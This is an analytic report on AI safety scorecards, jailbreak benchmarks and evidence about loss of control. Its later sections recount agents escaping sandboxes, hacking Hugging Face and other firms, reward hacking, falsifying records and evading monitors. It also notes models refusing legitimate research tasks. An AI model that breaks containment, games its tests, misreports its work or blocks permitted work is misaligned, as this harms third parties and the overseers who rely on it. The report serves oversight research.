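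Ten of the indicators concern information sharing. Several of these, such as publishing the instructions a company gives its model, are good practice but do little by themselves to stop an attack. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that proposal and still have excellent safeguards.

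The index also omits some important protections because companies keep them secret. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights from theft. It must also assume that official company reports are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved".

SaferAI has a similar problem. Stelling and colleagues warn that they may underrate companies that do more than they write down and overrate companies that break their promises. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing the results of its safety tests but released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. The researchers also checked whether a commitment existed but not how good it was, so a company could score well for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold was too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

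The index covers more than written policies, so it can sometimes show where a company's conduct falls short of its promises. Its reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but lowered the company's grade because Meta had enforced an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

### How much depends on the graders

The institute lets each reviewer decide how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. Reviewers can count a serious failure more heavily than several minor successes, but two reviewers who agree on every fact can still give different grades. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed. SaferAI, by contrast, publishes its weights and the reasoning behind all 780 marks, so anyone who disagrees with a mark can work out how changing it would affect the result.

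Small differences in the index deserve little attention because a single reviewer can produce them. If all seven reviewers graded every domain, and one lowered a company by a full letter in one domain, its overall score would fall by 1/42, or about 0.02. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so one opinion can count for more. With five reviewers in a domain, the fall would be about 0.03. OpenAI's score dropped by that much, from 2.31 to 2.28, which moved it from a C+ to a C because the boundary is 2.3. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is more than two points, far too wide for one reviewer's grade to explain.

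The two scorecards rank the five companies they share in nearly the same order, with only Meta and Google DeepMind swapping places. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the institute graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's list of indicators and evidence that SaferAI had collected, although its own reviewers did the scoring. Stelling and colleagues attribute the swap to what they chose to measure. Meta made more explicit commitments about modelling risks, while Google DeepMind tends to do better on scorecards that also count research.

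The Future of Life Institute is also not neutral. It campaigns for "a human future" and asks visitors to its website to take action on AI. It chose the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers, some of whom are campaigners too. Sneha Revanur, for example, founded a youth organisation that lobbies for AI regulation. The institute says it picked reviewers without conflicts of interest, and it left the grading to them. A panel worried about AI may well mark every company harshly, but that worry gives it no obvious reason to favour one company over another, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the letter grades.

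Anthropic came first despite the institute's views, and even though Max Tegmark, one of the institute's co-founders, signed the MisAnthropic Statement. This is consistent because the best of nine companies can still be unsafe, and Anthropic got only a D+ for existential safety.

An overall grade also mixes very different concerns, since reviewers considered user privacy, watermarks and military contracts alongside the risk of catastrophe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* fairly points out that military use alone doesn't make a model unsafe. For readers interested in loss of control, the separate domain grades are a better guide than the overall grade.

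Grades also go out of date quickly. The institute's reviewers used the 29 April version of Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic updated it on 26 May, eight days before the deadline for evidence. By the time the index appeared in July, its evidence was weeks old.

### The case for grading anyway

Both groups think imperfect grades are better than none. Stelling and colleagues argue that when one company makes a commitment, others find it harder to call that commitment impractical. They also expect public scores to put pressure on companies that care about their reputation with regulators and potential employees. Companies can use detailed marks to see what to fix, and investors and lawmakers can rely on them when they lack the time or expertise to judge a framework themselves. The Future of Life Institute adds that repeating the exercise makes progress and backsliding visible.

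There is little evidence yet that the scores change what companies do. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index after publishing a more detailed framework, but legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, so it might have published the framework anyway. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, even though it had come first in both 2025 editions.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Stelling and colleagues point out that without independent audits, outsiders can't tell whether a company's paperwork reflects how careful it is. Developers may soon have to allow such audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House group had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

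## Do safeguards on released models improve as fast as the models?

Outsiders can test a model that is already on sale without waiting for an audit. They can send it dangerous requests, or give it a task on which it could cheat, and record what it does. Several groups now run the same tests on models from many developers, so readers can compare how the models behave as well as what the companies promise.

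The results vary by type of danger and by developer. At the developers with the strongest protections, getting a model to help with biological misuse is much harder than it was a few years ago. At others, an attacker could still break the safeguards in mid-2026 for a few hundred dollars or less. There is less evidence on loss of control, and it is less encouraging.

### How Concordia AI combines capability and safety

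Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in late 2025. The first edition covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

Concordia AI's risk index combines two scores for each danger a model poses. The capability score measures how well the model does on tests of relevant skills, such as exploiting a flaw in software. The safety score measures how well it behaves, for example by refusing to help with a weapon. The index rises with the capability score and falls with the safety score.

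A simplified index, which is not Concordia AI's own formula, rises with a model's capability score and falls with its safety score. It multiplies the capability score by the number of points the safety score falls short of 100, then divides by 100. An older model with 50 for capability and 60 for safety gets 50 × 40 / 100, or 20. A newer model with 80 for capability needs a safety score of 75 to stay at 20. If its safety score is still 60, its index is 32, which is 60% higher.

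On this kind of index, safeguards keep pace with capability when the score stays level. But the index treats a safeguard as if it made the model less capable, when someone who bypasses the safeguard can use everything the model can do. The two models that score 20 are rated equally risky, yet a successful attacker gets a capability of 80 from one and only 50 from the other. A level score is therefore more reassuring about casual misuse than about determined attackers.

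### The 2025 baseline

In the year to the third quarter of 2025, the highest risk index that any model had reached rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. These figures are running records, so they cannot fall, even if every model released after an especially risky one is safer. The increases are therefore little evidence of whether the typical model became riskier.

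Some developers did better than the records suggest. The risk indices of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low for all four dangers while the models became more capable. The indices of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen rose early in the year, then fell for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical risks. But xAI's Grok became much riskier on loss of control, and Tencent's Hunyuan became much riskier on biology.

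Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had far higher capability scores than other models but about the same safety scores, as in the example where the index rises to 32. Concordia AI also identified the models for which no other model was both more capable and less safe, and most of these were reasoning models.

The models' skills grew at different rates. In a year, the top score rose from 55 to 92 on a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities and from 25 to 40 on a set of hacking exercises. Four models did better than human experts at finding what had gone wrong in a biological laboratory procedure. Knowledge relevant to chemical weapons grew slowly.

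Models often failed to refuse harmful questions. On one set of harmful biology questions, only 15% of models refused more than four in five, while 35% refused fewer than one in five. On a second set, 40% of models refused more than four in five, so the same models can look much safer or much more dangerous depending on who wrote the questions. For chemistry, refusal rates had barely improved over the year.

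Concordia AI also tested models against 31 known kinds of jailbreak. Only 40% of models scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting them, and only the Claude and GPT families did so consistently. Protection against misuse was achievable in 2025, since two companies had it, but most models were released without it.

### Two updates in 2026

In May 2026, Concordia AI announced the platform's first-quarter report in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, under a heading about improving misuse safeguards and stagnating loss-of-control safety. This was better news about misuse than the 2025 edition had given, but worse news about loss of control, where the recorded risk was already growing fastest.

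In August Concordia AI announced that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a key threshold. The rise may reflect changes in the measurement as well as in the models, because the organisation had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July, between the two announcements. The rise alone therefore does not show that safeguards fell far behind within months.

Dividing the rise exactly between the two would require scoring the same models under both versions. Results from the first version suggest that the new version accounts for a good part of it. Under the first version, the records rose by only 17% to 50% in a year. The best models had also scored 88 and 92 out of 100 on two of its three main cyber tests, which left little room to improve on those. A severalfold rise would therefore have been hard to produce with the old tests.

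The rise may still be real. Once models score close to full marks, a test can't measure their further progress, and a harder test may reveal gains the old one missed. But if the new index jumps when a model passes a threshold, a small gain in ability could produce a large change in the score.

The two announcements are also consistent with each other, because safeguards can improve while the index rises if capability grows faster. In the simplified index, if safety rises from 60 to 75 while capability doubles from 50 to 100, the index rises from 20 to 25.

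### How much work it takes to break a safeguard

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures safeguards by how long its experts need to get round them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared two leading systems released six months apart. AISI tested each for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on a wide range of harmful requests, in this case about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one in the earlier system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in the later one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

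This is the clearest published case of a safeguard improving quickly. Even so, the second system's protections would stop most casual attackers but not a skilled one who could spend seven hours, about one working day, on the attack. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and the answers its experts extract are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

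AISI attributes the progress to extra layers of protection at several companies. OpenAI trains its models to reason about safety rules before they answer. Anthropic runs filters that check conversations as they happen. Companies have also put more effort into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly.

Most of the work on safeguards has gone into biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, put the time needed to get help with biological misuse at five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. One reason for the difference is that a company may build a filter for a single kind of danger, which leaves the rest as exposed as before. Another is that some dangerous requests have few innocent uses, so a company can block them without annoying many customers. Hacking requests are harder to block because people who defend computer systems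 ask many of the same questions as people who attack them.

Davies also reported that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Developers can't fix a weakness in copies people have already downloaded.

AISI found almost no sign that more capable models are harder to break, so safeguards are unlikely to keep up without special effort. It compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks collected in a public competition. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack, if it can read a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it cannot. AISI judges that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much work the company puts into it.

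### Which developers' safeguards hold

AISI doesn't name the developers it tests or say whether the 10-minute and seven-hour systems came from the same company. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, names the developers it tests. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), its researchers attacked four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker with the same tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. They counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons.

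xAI's Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break. An attack that worked in every domain cost $58 to find, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

xAI's own target is to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions, but FAR.AI's attacks got answers to more than three in four. Although the questions and conditions were different, the choice of questions probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

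These figures measure how hard it is to find an attack with one set of tools, and the researchers stress that a model that withstands their tests isn't necessarily secure. The costs are for an attacker who puts in little effort. An expert's help increased the number of universal jailbreaks found for some models about tenfold.

FAR.AI argues that the models with weak safeguards could catch up soon, because every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other companies already defend against. This is partly because the researchers built their attacks by recombining known techniques, which made them unlikely to find a new kind of weakness. Still, two companies had defences that held against the attacks that broke the other two companies' models, and the other two could copy those defences without waiting for new research.

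Other tests mostly put the same companies ahead. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score on the Center's risk index in late 2025, with large differences between models. Anthropic and OpenAI also came first and second on both scorecards that grade companies' policies and conduct. Google DeepMind is the exception. It came third in the Future of Life Institute's index in July 2026, the same month FAR.AI reported breaking its model's safeguards for under $300. A company can evidently earn a respectable grade for its safety practices and still have a weak safeguard on a particular product.

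### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a larger set of tests from late 2026, includes Google's newer models. It covers 78 models, though not every test includes every model, and the biological and chemical tests each compare 54. Gray Swan sends each model requests for help with weapons, disguised by jailbreaks, some in a single message and others over a conversation. The score is the chance that one attempt succeeds, so lower is better. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of developers' training data.

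A third test measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task, for example by tampering with the check for whether the work is finished. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 ordinary tasks. These are the results for three models from mid-November.

| Model | Developer | Chemical break rate | Biological break rate | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
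| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

Gemini 4 Neon's safeguards failed about twice as often as GPT-6.2 Astra's in the biological test and four times as often in the chemical one. In July, FAR.AI found a much wider gap between the two companies, using older models and measuring the dollar cost of breaking safeguards rather than the failure rate. Google may have caught up since then, but the two measures can also give very different impressions of the same models.

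The gap between models is wider when more developers are compared. Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models without knowing which one they are talking to. In a contest held from 16 to 27 November 2026 with 24 models, participants broke NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant, in 11.4% of attempts, 38 times the 0.3% rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant.

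Many participants can succeed even when the success rate per attempt is low. For that contest, Gray Swan reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%, but 1,179 of the 4,508 participants, about one in four, managed at least one. Each attempt was a single user message, and participants sent more than 1,200 each on average. The competition figures aren't directly comparable with the rates in the table, where one attempt may be a whole conversation.

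Gray Swan sells AI security products, so it stands to gain if buyers worry about how easily models break. It has an independence policy for the tracker and says it publishes every result. Two entries in the tracker's change log for 2 December show why such a policy matters. One is a new result for the NVIDIA model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", the name of one of the company's own products. The other is a credit to Meta, itself a developer, on the reward-hacking test. Neither is evidence of bias. The tracker is also not fully independent of the British findings, because AISI took its figures on capability and resistance from joint work with Gray Swan.

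The tracker is more useful for comparing models than for following a developer's progress over time. Gray Swan gathers new attacks through its competitions and revises its benchmarks, so if attacks succeed more often against a later model, the attackers may have improved while the safeguard stayed the same. Measuring the trend fairly would require testing old and new models against the same attacks. Even then, the new model's developers may already know about attacks that were new when the old model came out.

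### Why loss of control looks worse

Testers can check a misuse safeguard fairly directly by asking the model for something harmful and seeing whether it provides it. This method doesn't work for loss of control, because the worry is what a model might do when nobody has asked for harm. Testers instead look for skills that an uncontrolled system would need and for undesirable behaviors that might become more serious.

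Models have quickly improved at skills they might need to copy themselves across the internet. AISI tested these skills with 11 simplified tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and still struggled to install a copy elsewhere and keep it running. AISI had seen no model try to copy itself without being told to.

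AISI also studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide what it can do. Models could do this when instructed, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automated monitor. Detection methods that worked well on small models were less accurate on a larger model and a more complex task. In this experiment, the safeguard did not keep up with capability, but AISI had not caught a model sandbagging without being instructed to.

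In Concordia AI's first edition, only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on an honesty test, and 30% scored below 50. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning because a dishonest model may misreport its abilities or intentions. That is reasonable, but the link is indirect, since a model that lies in a test may never resist its developers, and an honest one could still do damage through recklessness.

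Reward hacking is closer to the trouble that agents cause in practice, and here too the gap between developers is wide. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which Gray Swan added to the tracker five days earlier, cheated in 18.6%, or 23 times as often. At least one developer has therefore reduced reward hacking to a low level, or never had much of it. Both models date from November, so their results neither confirm nor refute Concordia AI's finding that loss-of-control safety was stagnating in the first quarter.

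One plausible reason for the lag is that a company can protect against biological misuse without changing the model, by adding a filter for a fairly narrow set of topics. Such a filter can't catch cheating, which happens during legitimate work and involves no forbidden topic. To prevent cheating, the developer has to change how the model behaves or monitor its work closely enough to notice.

### Comparisons that the tests don't support

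The most heavily defended system AISI tested took 40 times as much effort to break as one from six months earlier. The length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling about every eight months, or growing by a factor of 1.7 over six months. The first factor is more than twenty times the second, but one measures effort and the other measures task length, so the ratio doesn't show that safeguards were improving faster than capabilities.

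This calculation is meaningless because it compares protection against one danger with skill at another, and hours of an attacker's time can't be converted into hours of work that a model can do. It also generalizes from two systems to a whole industry. If AISI had compared two systems that each took 10 minutes to break, the same method would have shown no improvement in safeguards. AISI itself writes that progress can look "rapid or very muted" depending on which systems and dangers a tester picks. Its data cover only models released by October 2025, so they can't show whether the newest models are better protected.

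The tests support only a narrower judgement. The leading American developers' protections against biological misuse were once trivial to break and now take substantial effort, while their models' knowledge of biology has continued to grow. The results for cyberattacks are more mixed. Models' skills have grown fast, and AISI has often found safeguards against dangers other than biological misuse much easier to break. Progress by some developers has not improved the safeguards of those that have not done the work themselves.

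A test made up only of harmful requests can also be a poor measure of safeguards, because a model can score well by refusing almost everything. For *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, LatchBio, which makes software for biologists, tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it. Each combination received 61 routine research tasks and 46 that looked like real research but concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many of the combinations refused legitimate work at least as often as dangerous work. Such refusals of legitimate work delay scientists without doing much for safety.

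A single test result may also be out of date within a week, because a model's protection can change while its name stays the same. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, describes a public tracker of how models respond to risky biology questions. Scores changed from one day to the next, which SecureBio takes as evidence that companies were adjusting their filters.

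*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a 2026 GovAI report, points out that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work, compare them across models, or decide how much stronger they should become as capability grows. Without agreement on that last point, people who accept every figure in the table above can still disagree about whether a biological break rate of 2.9% is good enough.

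Tests of released models can also miss a safeguard that has stopped working. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes such a case. Three weeks before release, OpenAI gave SecureBio access to several versions of the model, including one with its outer biological filters switched off. Earlier OpenAI models had tended to refuse dangerous requests even without those filters, but this one rarely refused in a test about evading biosecurity screening. The protection trained into OpenAI's models had weakened between generations, although the new model's biological abilities had not made a distinct jump.

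SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in the test. The versions with full production safeguards had refused every request throughout. A tester with access only to the public product would have seen a perfect score before and after the repair, and could not have known that the refusals had for a time depended almost entirely on the outer filters.

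## Are models under control inside the companies that build them?

Companies often use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and they never release some models at all. This practice, called internal deployment, leaves a gap in oversight because outside testers such as FAR.AI and Gray Swan can test a model that is on sale, but not one that exists only on its developer's computers. An internal agent that misbehaves may also be able to reach the company's own research systems.

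Internal models often run with fewer safeguards than public ones, partly because companies switch off filters to measure what a model can do. A filter that blocks hacking requests, for example, also hides how well the model can hack. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, warning that models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". Chan added that the tests companies publish before a release may not reflect how they have used the model.

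### METR's assessment of four companies

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and read the models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assesses the companies' internal use of AI as a whole rather than one model at its release, so METR can repeat the assessment at regular intervals.

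METR asked whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. For example, agents might take over some of the company's computers for a project nobody had assigned. METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

"Means" covers what the agents could do. According to METR's *Progress Report* for March to June 2026, they could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's moves, skills they would need to hide from their developer.

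On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. METR relied mainly on real incidents, including some that companies had reported privately, and on cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour.

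A model's opportunity to misbehave undetected depends on the company's safeguards. The best models had to reason in ordinary language to do hard tasks, so a company that read this reasoning would probably notice a plot. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but the monitors varied in quality. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model and defeated the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors had no access to the researcher's own notes. METR thinks that with access they would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so it judged that a current model would find it very hard to do the same.

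METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The conclusion is about what agents could have done, and "plausibly" is weaker than "probably". The reassuring part also depends on the company investigating, and a company that suspects nothing has no reason to start an active investigation or a high-priority shutdown.

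### The terms METR accepted

The companies had no right to approve METR's public report, an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But each could decide which of its private information METR disclosed, and could ask METR to remove or anonymize details. METR mentioned such changes only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could also leave silently at any time before approving the use of its private information.

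METR admits the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It says its work depends on good relationships with companies, which is partly why it offered the silent exit and didn't contest most redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither well supported nor important to the assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions and sees the pilot as a step towards regular assessments with clearer rules on disclosure.

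These terms are understandable because companies were free to refuse the project, but they limit what readers can learn. The four companies stayed to the end, and readers would not know if a fifth had left. Readers also can't tell whether the worst monitoring was at one company or spread across all four, which matters if every developer has to be ready.

METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. No second industry-wide report appears to have come out by early December, although METR published several reviews of Anthropic alone in October and November. One of these, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing.

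METR had far more access for another review, which assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR therefore learned more from its greater access, but the public got little more to check. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access similar to employees'.

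### How OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, two months after METR published its four-company assessment, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions.

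The trouble began when the agents couldn't solve some tasks and looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, some of which were impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised.

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers,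 and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check.

OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then makes repairs and resumes testing |
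| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11 July | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face noticed an attack by one of OpenAI's models before OpenAI did. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public account that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies made contact. When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it did not know whose model had attacked it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

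About seven weeks passed between the first signs in May and the alert on 19 July. The leaders who handled the outage in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI already monitored the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in this test. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic because OpenAI made it in August, when it knew what to look for.

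OpenAI paused some of its training, strengthened its security and extended its monitoring. In September an agent got onto the internet again, this time during training. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the earlier upgrades had not been enough. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). Ending the run took 2.5 hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

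Detection time had therefore fallen from weeks to minutes, but the response was still slow. In August OpenAI had told staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the flagged activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If the September breach fell into that category, the response took about five times as long as the rule allowed.

### Anthropic's four incidents

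Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and described all four in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic and an outside partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open, so the models didn't have to defeat any barrier to get online.

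The models differed in how they treated signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model concluded it was on a replica of the internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

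Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, where fifteen outside systems installed it, and then gained access to a security company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

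These experiments led Anthropic to change its explanation. In July it had said that the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated and that the incidents were closer to operational failures. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It now blamed biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

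In a simulated version of such a test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply outside a simulation.

Other developers and testers had similar incidents. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed one (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*). Some incidents happened during tests outside the companies that built the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test at Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the institute had deliberately given it internet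 access. OpenAI reported that its models had also been involved in incidents during outside tests, including at the institute. METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### Containment, detection and disclosure

Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet, and a careful check of the set-up might have been enough to prevent them. OpenAI's case is harder to fix because it had tested its sandbox, and the agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", since agents will be much more capable in six months. OpenAI's second escape, less than three months after the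 first, supports her view. She wants developers to train models that aren't motivated to cheat, under rules that apply to every company.

Several safeguards that could have helped already existed. Anthropic found that the hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked its three main incidents. OpenAI found that running its models with ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than 100-fold. The public versions were therefore better protected than the models the companies were testing internally.

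Companies have a good reason to remove filters when they measure hacking ability, but they can leave monitoring on because it can alert staff without making the model less capable. OpenAI now requires reasoning to be monitored in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. However, one of Anthropic's new monitors, which reviews reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's biased reasoning misled the monitor as well. This weakens METR's argument that readable reasoning makes misbehaviour easy to catch, although Anthropic's live monitors caught the same behaviour reliably.

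The public knows only about incidents that a company has looked for, found and disclosed, so the known cases are a minimum. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test records and missed the fourth incident, a break-in in January. The company came across the missing records while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. The public learned of the break-in about eight months after it happened.

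Outside investigators could check only part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded the earlier activity in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the effectiveness of its safeguards. The investigators spent six days at the company and had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the records. One of these agents had taken part in the hack, and they couldn't confirm that it had been honest. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found these limits even more frightening than the incident.

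OpenAI invited the investigators back twice when they pointed out gaps in the data, and it gave them more than 1,000 unredacted records. METR was aware that companies might not invite outsiders in after future incidents if they expected it to harm them. METR says this concern affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but not its main conclusions.

### What the models were trying to do

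None of these investigations found a model trying to escape permanently or gain lasting power. Anthropic saw no goals beyond the assigned tasks, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide evidence. OpenAI's agents did cooperate, and many knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, though some refused to join in. OpenAI's agents also tried to disguise their cheating. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records studied contained falsified entries, but the ones investigators noticed were small, obvious tests. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

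The evidence about motives is weak, however, because much of it comes from what the models wrote. Anthropic had already withdrawn one explanation based on such writing. More generally, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a company's tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them.

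The break-in was equally serious for Hugging Face whether the agents were pursuing power or a better test score. Their aim matters more for predicting what happens next, because an agent trying to pass a test has less reason to keep itself running afterwards than one pursuing power. OpenAI had started these agents, so they don't neatly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, although the company didn't know what they were doing. Many of their runs ended early on 12 July, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply.

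## How soon do models with weaker safeguards reach the same capability?

People who want to misuse AI can choose the least protected model that meets their needs. A careful developer's safeguards therefore keep a dangerous ability from them only until another developer offers it with weaker safeguards.

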